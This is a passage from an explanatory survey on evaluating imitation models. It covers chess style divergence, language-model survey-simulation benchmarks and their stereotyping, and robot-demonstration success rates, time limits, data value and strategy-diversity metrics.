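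Suppose a player sacrifices a piece in one game out of five. A model that sacrifices equally often, but in different games, has captured something real about this player, but move matching gives it no credit for that. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* argues more generally that accuracy penalises the natural variation in a person's choices and can't detect a consistent tendency, because it judges every move in isolation.

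The paper models 16 twentieth-century champions by giving each an embedding in Maia-2 and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Its alternative to accuracy compares the whole collection of a champion's moves with the whole collection of the model's. The researchers describe each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers, and compress that description to a point on a plane. They divide the plane into a 15 × 15 grid and count what share of the moves falls in each cell. If $P$ is the champion's distribution over cells and $Q$ the model's, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

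$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers also tried letting the model look ahead with a short search before it moved.

| Compared with the champion's training games | Move accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
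| Maia-2, given only a high rating | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with the champion's embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

Search cut accuracy by almost half but improved the score on the new style measure, so the two measures disagree about whether search helps. The style measure does distinguish between champions, since a champion's held-out games were never more than 0.069 from the same champion's training games and never less than 0.101 from another champion's. But by this measure, the best model is, on average, about as far from its champion as the two most similar champions are from each other.

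There are other reasons for doubt. Without search, the model always played its most probable move, which removed variety that sampling would have kept. The paper warns that search and compression may smooth the distributions, making them look more alike. It also compares each model only with its own champion. Comparing the Tal model with Karpov's games would show whether search brings the model closer to Tal in particular or to players in general. The grid also counts moves without regard to whether they suited the position, so a model could sacrifice pieces at the right rate but in the wrong positions and still score well.

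### Language models and whole populations

The chess tests compare a model with one recorded move per position. Surveys provide a better reference, because hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of this kind, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and gambles. In one part of the benchmark, with 7,167 test cases, the model predicts the answers of a dataset's whole population, such as US workers on a crowdsourcing site. In the other, with 6,343 cases from five large surveys, it predicts the answers of a group defined by one characteristic, such as people aged 30–49.

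The score compares the model's distribution $Q$ with the people's distribution $P$ by total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. It then asks how much closer the model comes than the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every option the same probability:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

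When people split evenly, the denominator is zero, so in practice Hu and colleagues divide by its average over the dataset. With the simple formula, the population that chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives these scores:

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 1/3 each | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | −50 |

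The model that always picks A is the best possible at matching individual people, and here it comes last.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest, averaging 40.8 over the two parts. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than assuming that people answer at random. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Many did worse than this uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and humour.

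Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, helped by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions tuning made the models worse. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to give one good answer. However, Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' answers from their next-word probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the methods may account for part of the difference.

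### Why naming a group can lower the score

Every model Hu and colleagues examined scored lower when simulating a named group than when simulating the general population on the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.9 points, compared with 5.0 for political views and 1.2 for gender.

The comparison can't show that the labels do harm. Suppose 60% of a population answers yes to a question, and 80% of its most religious members do. A model gives 60% for the population and 75% for the religious group.

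| Prediction | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, no group named | The population | 100 |
| 75%, group named | The group | 83 |
| 60%, no group named | The group | 33 |

SimBench would record a drop of 17 points, from 100 to 83, even though the label raised the model's score on this group from 33 to 83. To find out whether a label helps, the evaluator has to score the model's predictions with and without it against the same group's answers. Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which groups differ most, and they note that the drops probably overstate the difficulty on ordinary questions.

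### A table of averages as a rival

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with a lookup table, a control that survey benchmarks usually lack. They used the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, and the World Values Survey, which covers people in 63 countries. Each model received a real respondent's age group, sex, education and similar details, and predicted that person's answers. The table gave the most common answer among other real people with the same details, or among a broader group if there were too few such people. The researchers built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

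On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, while a standard statistical model (logistic regression) reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8% and the best language model 27.7%. Many of those questions use ten-point scales, which make exact matches hard, but the models did no better when near misses received partial credit.

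The comparison favors the table, which was built from thousands of answers to the test questions, while the language models received none. People usually simulate a survey because they haven't run it, so they wouldn't have such a table. Language models may therefore still be useful for new questions. But an accuracy of 58.9% is not evidence of insight into individuals, because a method that uses only group averages does just as well.

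Small changes in presentation also affected the answers. Reversing the order of the options on the American survey changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions, while running the same prompt twice changed only 1–3%. Prompts used to compare two labels should therefore differ only in the label.

### How a correct average can hide stereotyping

The models in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's test did much better on whole populations. When they gave a probability for each answer, their overall distributions for the American survey were very close to the real ones (Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011–0.023), but an evaluator who checked only these distributions would have missed a serious fault.

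Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. The first group averages 5 and the second averages 6, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. A model that answers 5 for every member of the first group and 6 for every member of the second gets both group averages and the overall average exactly right. But its answers imply that a person's group determines their answer, when it actually tells you little about it.

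Chen, Zhu and Zheng detect this by calculating what share of the variation in answers lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

This is 0.25/(0.25 + 4) ≈ 6% for the people in the example and 100% for the model. The stereotyping index is the difference between the two, here 94 percentage points.

Real models erred in the same direction. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government should provide for people, but by 74 points in the simulation. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

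Anyone who uses a simulation to decide which group to address needs it to identify the right one. For each question and characteristic, Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked whether the simulation identified the group that held an attitude most strongly. When Sonnet gave one answer per simulated person, its answers indicated the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

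An evaluator can get a population's answers from a language model by asking once for the whole distribution ("what percentage of people would choose each option?") or by asking the model many times to answer as one person and counting the answers. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *BehaviorBench*, on nine tasks built from economic games and a personality questionnaire.

They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers have to move to turn the model's distribution into the people's. These are the results for the first round of the games, with all choices put on a scale from 0 to 100:

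| Model | Error when sampled | Error when stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Centaur is a language model further trained on records of psychology experiments. Over all nine tasks, it ranked second when sampled and last when stated. Across all the models, the two rankings correlated at only 0.51.

The two methods require different abilities, since stating a distribution takes information about people in general, while producing one by sampling requires the model to vary its own answers in the right proportions. When asked, a model may correctly state that 60% of people choose A, 30% B and 10% C. But if it answers as a typical person in every sample, it picks A each time, and the evaluator counts 100% for A.

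Results from the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give away, suggest that this happens. All nine proprietary models had the same error when sampled, 25.8, which would be unlikely unless they nearly always gave the same answer. Centaur has the opposite profile, probably because it was trained to predict single choices, not to describe populations.

The same tension exists between predicting individuals well and predicting populations well. When a model has little information about someone, the safest guess is a typical answer, but guessing that way for everyone removes the variety found in a real population. Among the seven models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53–70% of the human standard deviation, while Centaur reproduced 93%. Centaur ranked second of 20 models on populations but 18th on individuals.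 Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on both, so a model can do well at both tasks.

An evaluator should use the method that matches the intended use. Someone who wants to forecast a poll result can ask the model to state the distribution of answers. Simulating a market of a thousand buyers requires each buyer to act separately, so only sampling tests the relevant ability. SimBench scores its tuned models on stated distributions, and a high score there is weak evidence that sampling from the same model would produce a realistic crowd.

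### Choosing the groups

Even after conditioning on a group, a model can match the group perfectly without resembling anyone in it, because the group is still a mixture of people who behave differently. If the label is "drivers under 30" and the group consists of Ana and Dora, the reference again mixes two people who pass on opposite sides. Similarly, chess players rated 1500 include both cautious and reckless players.

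Narrower groups are less mixed but also smaller, which makes the reference unreliable. Suppose a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question and 25 of its members are surveyed. The share who say yes will differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points on average, so even a model that states the true figure will seem about 8 points off. With 2,500 people, the average error is 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues left out combined groups, such as women aged 30–49, because the samples would be too small, although they note that models' biases often appear in such combinations.

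Huang and colleagues estimate the noise in the reference by drawing new samples from the real answers, with repeats allowed, and measuring how far the samples fall from the original. The best model's error was on average 4.6 times larger than this noise, so noise was not the main reason for the models' errors.

Somebody also has to decide how much each group counts. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to a majority and 10% to a minority:

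| Model | Majority | Minority | Weighted by population | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 50 | 86 | 70 |
| Second | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

More data can't determine which weighting is right, because the first model is better for predicting a national vote and the second is better if the simulation is supposed to serve both groups equally well.

Weights can also correct for a sample that doesn't resemble the population, and an evaluator can check whether this correction matters. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recalculated the real answer distributions with the surveys' official weights and found almost no change. Hu and colleagues apply such weights where a dataset provides them. They also use at most 500 questions per dataset, so that the largest datasets don't dominate the overall score. A different limit would change the models' averages and might change their ranking.

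## Robot trials: success rate, time limits and variety of strategies

Robot researchers usually run a policy a number of times and count the runs that complete the task. They can check completion without comparing the robot to a person, for example by seeing whether a nut is on its rod. But the success rate also depends on how long the robot is allowed to take, and the choice of time limit can favour some demonstrators over others. The success rate also doesn't show which of several good strategies the robot used.

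### Six operators with labels

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected a widely used set of mixed demonstrations for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* and released it as robomimic. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones, each recording 50 demonstrations for most tasks. The researchers labelled two people "Better" (experienced), two "Okay" (adequate) and two "Worse" (inexperienced).

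The two relevant tasks are Can and Square. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it places a square nut on a rod, which takes more precision. The higher-rated pairs are also faster, with Square demonstrations averaging about 9 seconds for the Better pair, 13 for the Okay pair and 18 for the Worse pair.

The 2021 comparison included behaviour cloning with and without memory of earlier steps. These are the success rates on Square:

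| Training data | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six people | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator, recorded separately | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the Worse pair's demonstrations to the Better pair's lowered the success rate of policies without memory but raised it for policies with memory. This fits the earlier point that a policy with memory can infer whose style it is following and stick to it. Even with memory, training on 300 demonstrations from six people gave a lower success rate than training on 200 from one experienced operator.

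The absolute figures are probably too high because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 runs per test, and reported the best result. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 70% and the tests were independent, the best would score about 83% by chance. *DexSuite* (2026) measured this bias for one type of policy by retesting the best version on new runs, and the success rate fell by 7 percentage points on average.

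Choosing a version by how well it predicts held-out actions doesn't solve the problem. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version with the lowest held-out loss, it had a success rate 10–100% lower, in relative terms, than the best version. Luck in which version scored best explains some of the smaller gaps, but it doesn't explain why a policy that predicts people's actions well would fail completely.

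### How many Worse demonstrations replace a Better one

The table shows that Better demonstrations are more useful than Worse ones, but not how many extra Worse demonstrations would make up the difference. Guo and colleagues measured this in November 2026. To compare two groups of demonstrations, their data multiple divides the number needed from one group by the number needed from the other to train policies with the same success rate.

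The researchers trained policies with memory on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations from the four Better and Worse operators. The Worse share of each Square set was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Up to 24 training runs for each combination produced 768 policies for Square, and a smaller experiment on Can produced another 216. They tested the final version of each policy, not the best one, from the same 100 starting positions. Each trial lasted until the robot succeeded or 200 seconds had passed. Because they recorded the time of each success, they could score the same trials under any shorter limit.

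To read off the multiple, they converted each success rate $y$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, and plotted it against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. They fitted parallel lines to the Better and Worse results. The multiple $k$ comes from the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the vertical distance divided by the slope $\beta$:

$$\ln k = \frac{\bar z_{\text{Better}} - \bar z_{\text{Worse}}}{\beta}$$

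Here $\bar z$ is a group's average log-odds over all dataset sizes. With a slope of 1.6 and a vertical distance of 0.7, $\ln k = 0.44$ and $k = 1.55$, so it takes 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones.

| Time limit | Multiple on Square | Multiple on Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

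On Square, most of the Worse operators' disadvantage comes from slowness. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on their data succeeded in 35% of runs within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. The success rate of policies trained on Better data rose only from 55% to 57%. On a log scale, the longer limit removed 75% of the difference in data value on Square but only 24% on Can. Most of the failures on Can remain even with extra time, so the Worse operators' data there must have other weaknesses.

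Treating the lines as parallel is a simplification. On Square, the lines for sets with Worse demonstrations were slightly shallower, which would make the multiple grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations. The figure of 1.55 is therefore a summary over the sizes tested, and isn't a reliable guide for a team planning to collect thousands of demonstrations.

The policies also copied their demonstrators' habits. In successful Square runs with a single grasp, the Worse policies took 1.95 times as long from grasp to goal as the Better policies, compared with 1.74 times in the demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, the Worse policies had to grasp the nut again in 27% of runs, against 9% for the Better ones. The success rate at 100 seconds reflects almost none of these differences. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Eval-Actions*, where they point out that a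 robot that places a cup after several jerky attempts gets the same label as one that does it smoothly.

### What a time limit decides

A time limit is part of the reward. If $t_{\text{success}}$ is the time at which a run first succeeds, an evaluator who uses a limit $T$ is measuring the return

$$V_T(\pi) = P(t_{\text{success}} \le T)$$

and a different $T$ gives a different reference standard. The choice rarely gets much attention because it looks like a technical setting.

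Mandlekar and colleagues based their time limits on the average length of the demonstrations. For Square, they allowed 20 seconds for policies trained on data from the single experienced operator and 25 seconds for policies trained on data from the six people. The demonstrators' pace therefore affected what counted as success, and a faster group might have led to a stricter limit.

A time limit set this way can be too short for some of the people who provided the data. On Square, 13 of the 100 Worse demonstrations run past 25 seconds, and none of the Better ones do. A model that copied the two Worse operators perfectly could therefore fail up to 13% of its runs just by being as slow as they were. The test requires a pace that suits the faster operators as well as a correct result, which the evaluator may not realize.

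The time limit can determine which of two policies has the higher success rate. Suppose one policy succeeds in half of its runs, always after 10 seconds, and another succeeds in 60% of its runs, always after 40 seconds.

| Time limit | Success, fast policy | Success, slow policy | Successes per minute, fast | Successes per minute, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 50% | 0% | 1.71 | 0 |
| 100 seconds | 50% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
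| 200 seconds | 50% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The last two columns show throughput, which Guo and colleagues recommend as an alternative to reporting success at several limits. It is the number of successes divided by the total running time, with every failure counted as lasting until the limit. Throughput therefore also reflects speed. With a 100-second limit, the Worse policies on Square had success rates close to those of the Better ones but achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of time. Throughput still depends on the limit, because a longer limit adds to the time counted for each failure. In the table, changing the limit changes which policy has the higher throughput.

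The evaluator should therefore set the time limit to suit the robot's intended use. A robot on an assembly line may have 25 seconds before the next part arrives, while one that tidies a kitchen overnight can take much longer. The time limit also affects which data is worth buying. Worse demonstrations on Square take 1.93 times as long to record, so under the 25-second limit they are cheaper only if the Worse operators earn less than 1/(1.93 × 1.55), or about a third, of the Better operators' hourly pay. Under the 100-second limit, the threshold is 47%.

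### Why a mixed set falls short of its parts

Knowing the value of each group's demonstrations separately, one might expect to calculate the value of a mixture. If a Better demonstration counts as 1, a Worse one on Square counts as 1/1.55 = 0.65 under the 25-second limit. For a set with a Worse share $p$, Guo and colleagues' additive prediction is

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k}$$

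With equal shares, the average demonstration is worth 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82 of a Better one. The mixed set should therefore need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set, or about 49 to match 40 Better ones.

In the experiment, it needed 1.37 times as many, or about 55. That is 13% more than predicted (95% interval 6–21%). On Can, it needed 9% more than predicted (interval 1–17%).

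This excess on Square stayed at 13–14% under every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, whereas the gap between the two groups shrank as the limit increased. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on half Better and half Worse demonstrations succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 52% for policies trained only on Worse ones. With 24 demonstrations, the two did equally well.

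The extra weight that the Worse demonstrations get in training because of their length doesn't cause the excess. Training normally picks moments at random from all the recordings, so longer recordings supply more of them. In a half-and-half set, the Worse demonstrations supplied 66% of the training samples. Guo and colleagues also trained policies with a method that first picks a demonstration at random and then a moment within it, which gives each demonstration equal weight. The excess was 14% with this method and 15% with the usual one.

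A remaining possibility is that fast and slow operators make different movements in the same situation, which gives the model conflicting targets. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate it. Even within the Better pair, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one operator did better on average than policies trained on a total of 40 from both. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 30% to 44%.

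Worse demonstrations that a team already has are still worth using. In four tests, Guo and colleagues added as many Worse demonstrations as there were Better ones, and success rose each time, though the added demonstrations helped less than their separate value suggests.

### Labels and useful data

The labels don't even rank the individual operators reliably. Guo and colleagues compared each of the six with the average Better operator on Square. The multiples, where lower is better, were 1.20 and 1.58 for the two Okay operators and 2.53 and 1.41 for the two Worse operators, so one Worse operator produced more useful data than one Okay operator. These estimates rest on three training runs per operator, so the exact order is uncertain, but the two Worse operators clearly differ a lot.

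Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge each demonstration by its effect on the policy instead. They train a policy, run it, and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how the expected return would change if a demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

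$H$ is the length of the run. The term $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of the policy's own action $a'$ in situation $s'$ would rise if the recorded action $a$ in situation $s$ had extra weight. A demonstration scores well if it raises the probability of the actions in successful runs more than that of the actions in failed ones.

Agia and colleagues tested this on three robomimic tasks. The data selected by a rival method that favours varied but predictable demonstrations had the best human labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those trained on the rival's. A version of CUPID that also penalises erratic demonstrations beat selection by human labels in three of five comparisons.

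How much data to keep depended on the task. On Lift, where the robot only has to pick up a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations did better than the published policy trained on all of them. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered success. We can't decide whether to keep a demonstration from a label on the person who made it, because a demonstration that is redundant in one dataset may be essential in another.

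In one of their real-robot tasks, removing "low-quality" data also removed a useful strategy. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The policy trained on all of them only ever slid the bin. When Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and the policy failed every time. Selecting data with CUPID restored the pick-up strategy and raised success to 84–88%. The rival method wrongly rated the more variable pick-up demonstrations as poor, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. CUPID had an advantage here because its selection used failures with the altered bin. The success rate before the change would not have shown that the second strategy was worth keeping.

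### When good demonstrations don't fit together

Demonstrations from two people can work badly together as training data even when both people demonstrate the task well. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, describe one person who reaches across the table and then down to grasp a nut, and another who reaches down and then across. To test the effect on the Square task, they trained a policy on 50 demonstrations from a proficient operator and then added data from one operator at a time.

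| Added demonstrations | Success with all of them | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | – |
| More from the same operator | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| From a second operator | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| From a third operator | 37.3% | 42.7% |
| From a fourth operator | 27.3% | 37.3% |

Their filter gives each new action $a$ a compatibility score. Where the original policy is uncertain about what to do, any action scores 1. In familiar situations, the score is

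$$1 - \min\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\; 1\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the original policy's action and $\lambda$ sets how large a difference is acceptable. Filtering helped in each case on Square. It was no cure, though. In another task, placing a hammer in a drawer, the fourth operator's data cut success from 24.7% to 4.0%, and filtering left it there.

This filter uses the first person's demonstrations as the standard. If Ana records first, Dora's turns to the right score 0 wherever the policy is familiar with the situation. If Dora records first, Ana's turns are incompatible instead. The scores therefore don't measure who drives better.

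Gandhi and colleagues found that adding another person's data could lower success, while Guo and colleagues found that it raised success every time. The type of policy may explain much of this difference. Gandhi and colleagues used simple networks that respond to the current situation, while Guo and colleagues used networks that have memory and can represent several alternative actions. In the 2021 results, Worse data likewise hurt the policy without memory and helped the one with it.

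Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied how much the shapes of demonstrated movements differed. As variety increased, the success rate first rose because the policies became more robust, then fell when it became unclear which strategy to follow. The best amount of variety was lower with more data or an easier task. For a large pretrained model, more variety tended to reduce success.

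### Measuring how many strategies a policy uses

All these studies value variety in the data only for its effect on success. Jia and colleagues also measure whether the policy reproduces the variety. Their benchmark, D3IL, assigns every run to one of a fixed set of strategies $B$, such as the 24 routes past the six obstacles in its Avoiding task. If $\pi(\beta)$ is the share of a policy's runs that use strategy $\beta$, the behaviour entropy is

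$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_{\beta \in B} \pi(\beta)\, \log_{|B|} \pi(\beta)$$

The score is 0 if the policy always uses the same strategy and 1 if it uses all of them equally often. Raising the number of available strategies to the power of the score gives the number of equally used strategies that would produce the same score. A policy can score fairly high even if it never uses half of the strategies. With 24 routes, for example, a policy that uses only 12, all equally often, scores 0.78, since $24^{0.78} \approx 12$.

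This measure can also mistake a rigid policy for a varied one. Suppose a robot starts on the left side of the room in half of its runs and on the right side in the others, and it always passes the post on the side where it started. Its behaviour entropy is 1, although it never makes a choice. Jia and colleagues therefore also run the policy several times from each starting state $s_0$, calculate the entropy for that state, and average over $S_0$ starting states:

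$$\mathcal{H}(\pi \mid s_0) \approx -\frac{1}{S_0} \sum_{s_0} \sum_{\beta \in B} \pi(\beta \mid s_0)\, \log_{|B|} \pi(\beta \mid s_0)$$

The robot that passes on its starting side scores 0 on this conditional version.

The table shows results for two tasks, Avoiding and Pushing. Avoiding always starts from the same position. In Pushing, the robot pushes two blocks into two zones, which it can do in four ways. Each figure is an average over six trained networks.

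| Type of policy | Avoiding: success | Avoiding: entropy | Pushing: success | Pushing: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (BC-GPT) | 83.3% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Hidden style variable (VAE-ACT) | 85.1% | 0.22 | 95.1% | 0.07 |
| Clustered actions (BeT) | 74.7% | 0.84 | 72.4% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion (DDPM-GPT) | 92.7% | 0.90 | 84.7% | 0.86 |
| Diffusion, several actions at once (DDPM-ACT) | 89.9% | 0.86 | 92.0% | 0.86 |

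A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so different noise can lead to different strategies. On Avoiding, the first diffusion policy had a higher success rate and higher entropy than the deterministic one. Its entropy of 0.90 corresponds to about 17 equally used routes. On Pushing, success rate and entropy ranked the policies differently, and the policy with the highest success rate nearly always used one strategy from a given start.

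The deterministic policies averaged 83% success on Avoiding, but results varied widely among the six networks, with a standard deviation of 40.8 percentage points. Five networks that always succeeded and one that always failed would produce this same standard deviation. Such a split makes sense for policies that repeat a single route from a fixed start. An engineer who trained one such network would probably see a success rate of either 100% or 0%.

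Policies had more difficulty combining success with variety as tasks became more complex. When the robot had to sort four blocks by colour, using exact block positions as input, the most successful policy succeeded 56.5% of the time with an entropy of 0.11, while the most varied policy succeeded 33.7% of the time with an entropy of 0.37.

### When an entropy of 1 is wrong

An entropy of 1 is the right target in D3IL because Jia and colleagues balanced the data, collecting four demonstrations of each Avoiding route and 500 of each Pushing strategy. A policy that scores 1 therefore matches the dataset. People choosing freely would probably prefer some routes to others, but the dataset doesn't measure how often they would choose each one.

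The conditional version needs strategies to be balanced at each starting position, not just over the whole dataset. Pushing has 500 demonstrations of each strategy, but their starting positions vary. People may have tended to push the nearer block first, which would make their choices from any given start quite predictable. In that case, a policy that chose at random would score higher than one that copied them faithfully. Avoiding doesn't have this problem, because all of its demonstrations begin in the same place.

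When people's choices are uneven, the evaluator should compare the policy's proportions with theirs. If $p(\beta)$ is the share of people's runs that use strategy $\beta$, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\beta \in B} |\pi(\beta) - p(\beta)|$$

Here is what several measures would show if people passed the post on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in 20%:

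| Policy's runs, left and right | Entropy | TVD | Excess log-loss | Recall in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.72 | 0 | 0 bits | 93% |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 bits | 97% |
| 20% and 80% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.20 bits | 74% |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.20 | Infinite | 80% |

Entropy is highest for the policy that splits evenly. Comparing the policy's entropy with the people's doesn't help much, because a policy with the proportions reversed has the same entropy, 0.72. The distance ranks the faithful policy first, but it ranks a policy that never goes right above one that goes right too often. Excess log-loss reverses that order because its penalty for a missing strategy has no upper limit.

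The last column uses a measure from Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Mode recall is the expected share of the demonstrators' behaviour that belongs to strategies the policy uses at least once in $N$ tries:

$$\text{recall@}N = \sum_{\beta \in B} p(\beta)\,\big[1 - (1-\pi(\beta))^N\big]$$

Measuring the variety of strategies is useful when a planning program will choose among several proposals, because each strategy then only has to be available. The measure does not test whether the policy uses each strategy as often as the demonstrators did, and a policy that splits evenly between strategies scores higher than one that matches the demonstrators' proportions.

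A reasonable test for uneven choices would combine the distance with recall, as follows.

1. Choose a set of starting states and record several human runs from each.
2. Run one trained policy many times from the same states, and count failures as a separate category so that a policy can't gain by failing in varied ways.
3. Calculate the distance for each state and average the results. Report recall beside it to expose missing strategies.
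4. Estimate how large the distance would be for a perfect copy, given the number of runs. With 20 runs, a perfect copy of the 80–20 drivers would be off by 0.07 on average.

The evaluator must also decide whether to count each person or each run equally. If Ana recorded four times as many runs as Dora, an 80% to 20% split between their habits reflects the recording schedule, not how common those habits are.

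### Recording several choices from the same state

The first step is rarely possible with existing data, because most robot datasets record one action in each exact situation. If a person turned left here and another turned right from a slightly different position, the data fits two explanations: both would vary their choice, or the small difference in position decided it. Chia and colleagues studied how this affects diffusion policies, which tend to memorise small datasets. They measured errors by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, this time between sets of actions:

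$$\underbrace{W_1(\pi, \pi_E)}_{\text{policy's error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{W_1(\pi, \hat P_k)}_{\text{error in memorising}} + \underbrace{W_1(\hat P_k, \pi_E)}_{\text{error in sampling}}$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat P_k$ is the $k$ actions recorded in a situation. If the learned policy memorises the records almost perfectly, the first term on the right is small and most of the policy's error comes from the second term. One recorded action can't represent a demonstrator who uses four strategies, so the second term falls only when $k$ rises.

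A test of this used an artificial task with four equally common strategies and gave each policy 1,000 recorded actions. When the data had one action in each of 1,000 situations, the trained policy's conditional entropy was 0 in the situations it had seen. When the data had 100 actions in each of 10 situations, it was 1. The single-action policy caught up when given 100,000 records instead, so recording several actions per situation mainly matters when data is scarce.

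They then applied the idea to a simulated truck-unloading task by asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. The resulting policy was closer to the demonstrator, and succeeded more often in single runs, than one trained on an ordinary dataset of the same size. This method needs a demonstrator that can choose an action repeatedly from an identical state, such as a planning program or a person using a simulator that resets.

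The Avoiding task already meets this condition at the start of each run, where 96 demonstrations begin from one position. This may be partly why diffusion policies did so well on it.

### Success and variety together

However, a policy trained on balanced demonstrations from the same state can still favor one strategy. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the block-pushing task Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so the robot could rotate it either way. They paired every training demonstration with its mirror image, but all ten of their diffusion policies settled on one direction, using it in 97.6% of runs on average.

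The preferred direction differed between policies. An evaluator who pooled the runs of all ten could see a good mix of directions that no single policy produced, so the test above uses one trained policy at a time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to the way training pairs actions with random noise. When similar noise is paired with both clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations, the network learns an average response and then drifts to one side. They instead paired similar actions with similar noise. On three tasks with two strategies, the less common strategy became 6 to 15 times as frequent. Task performance stayed strong, but the success rate alone would have given little reason to make this change.

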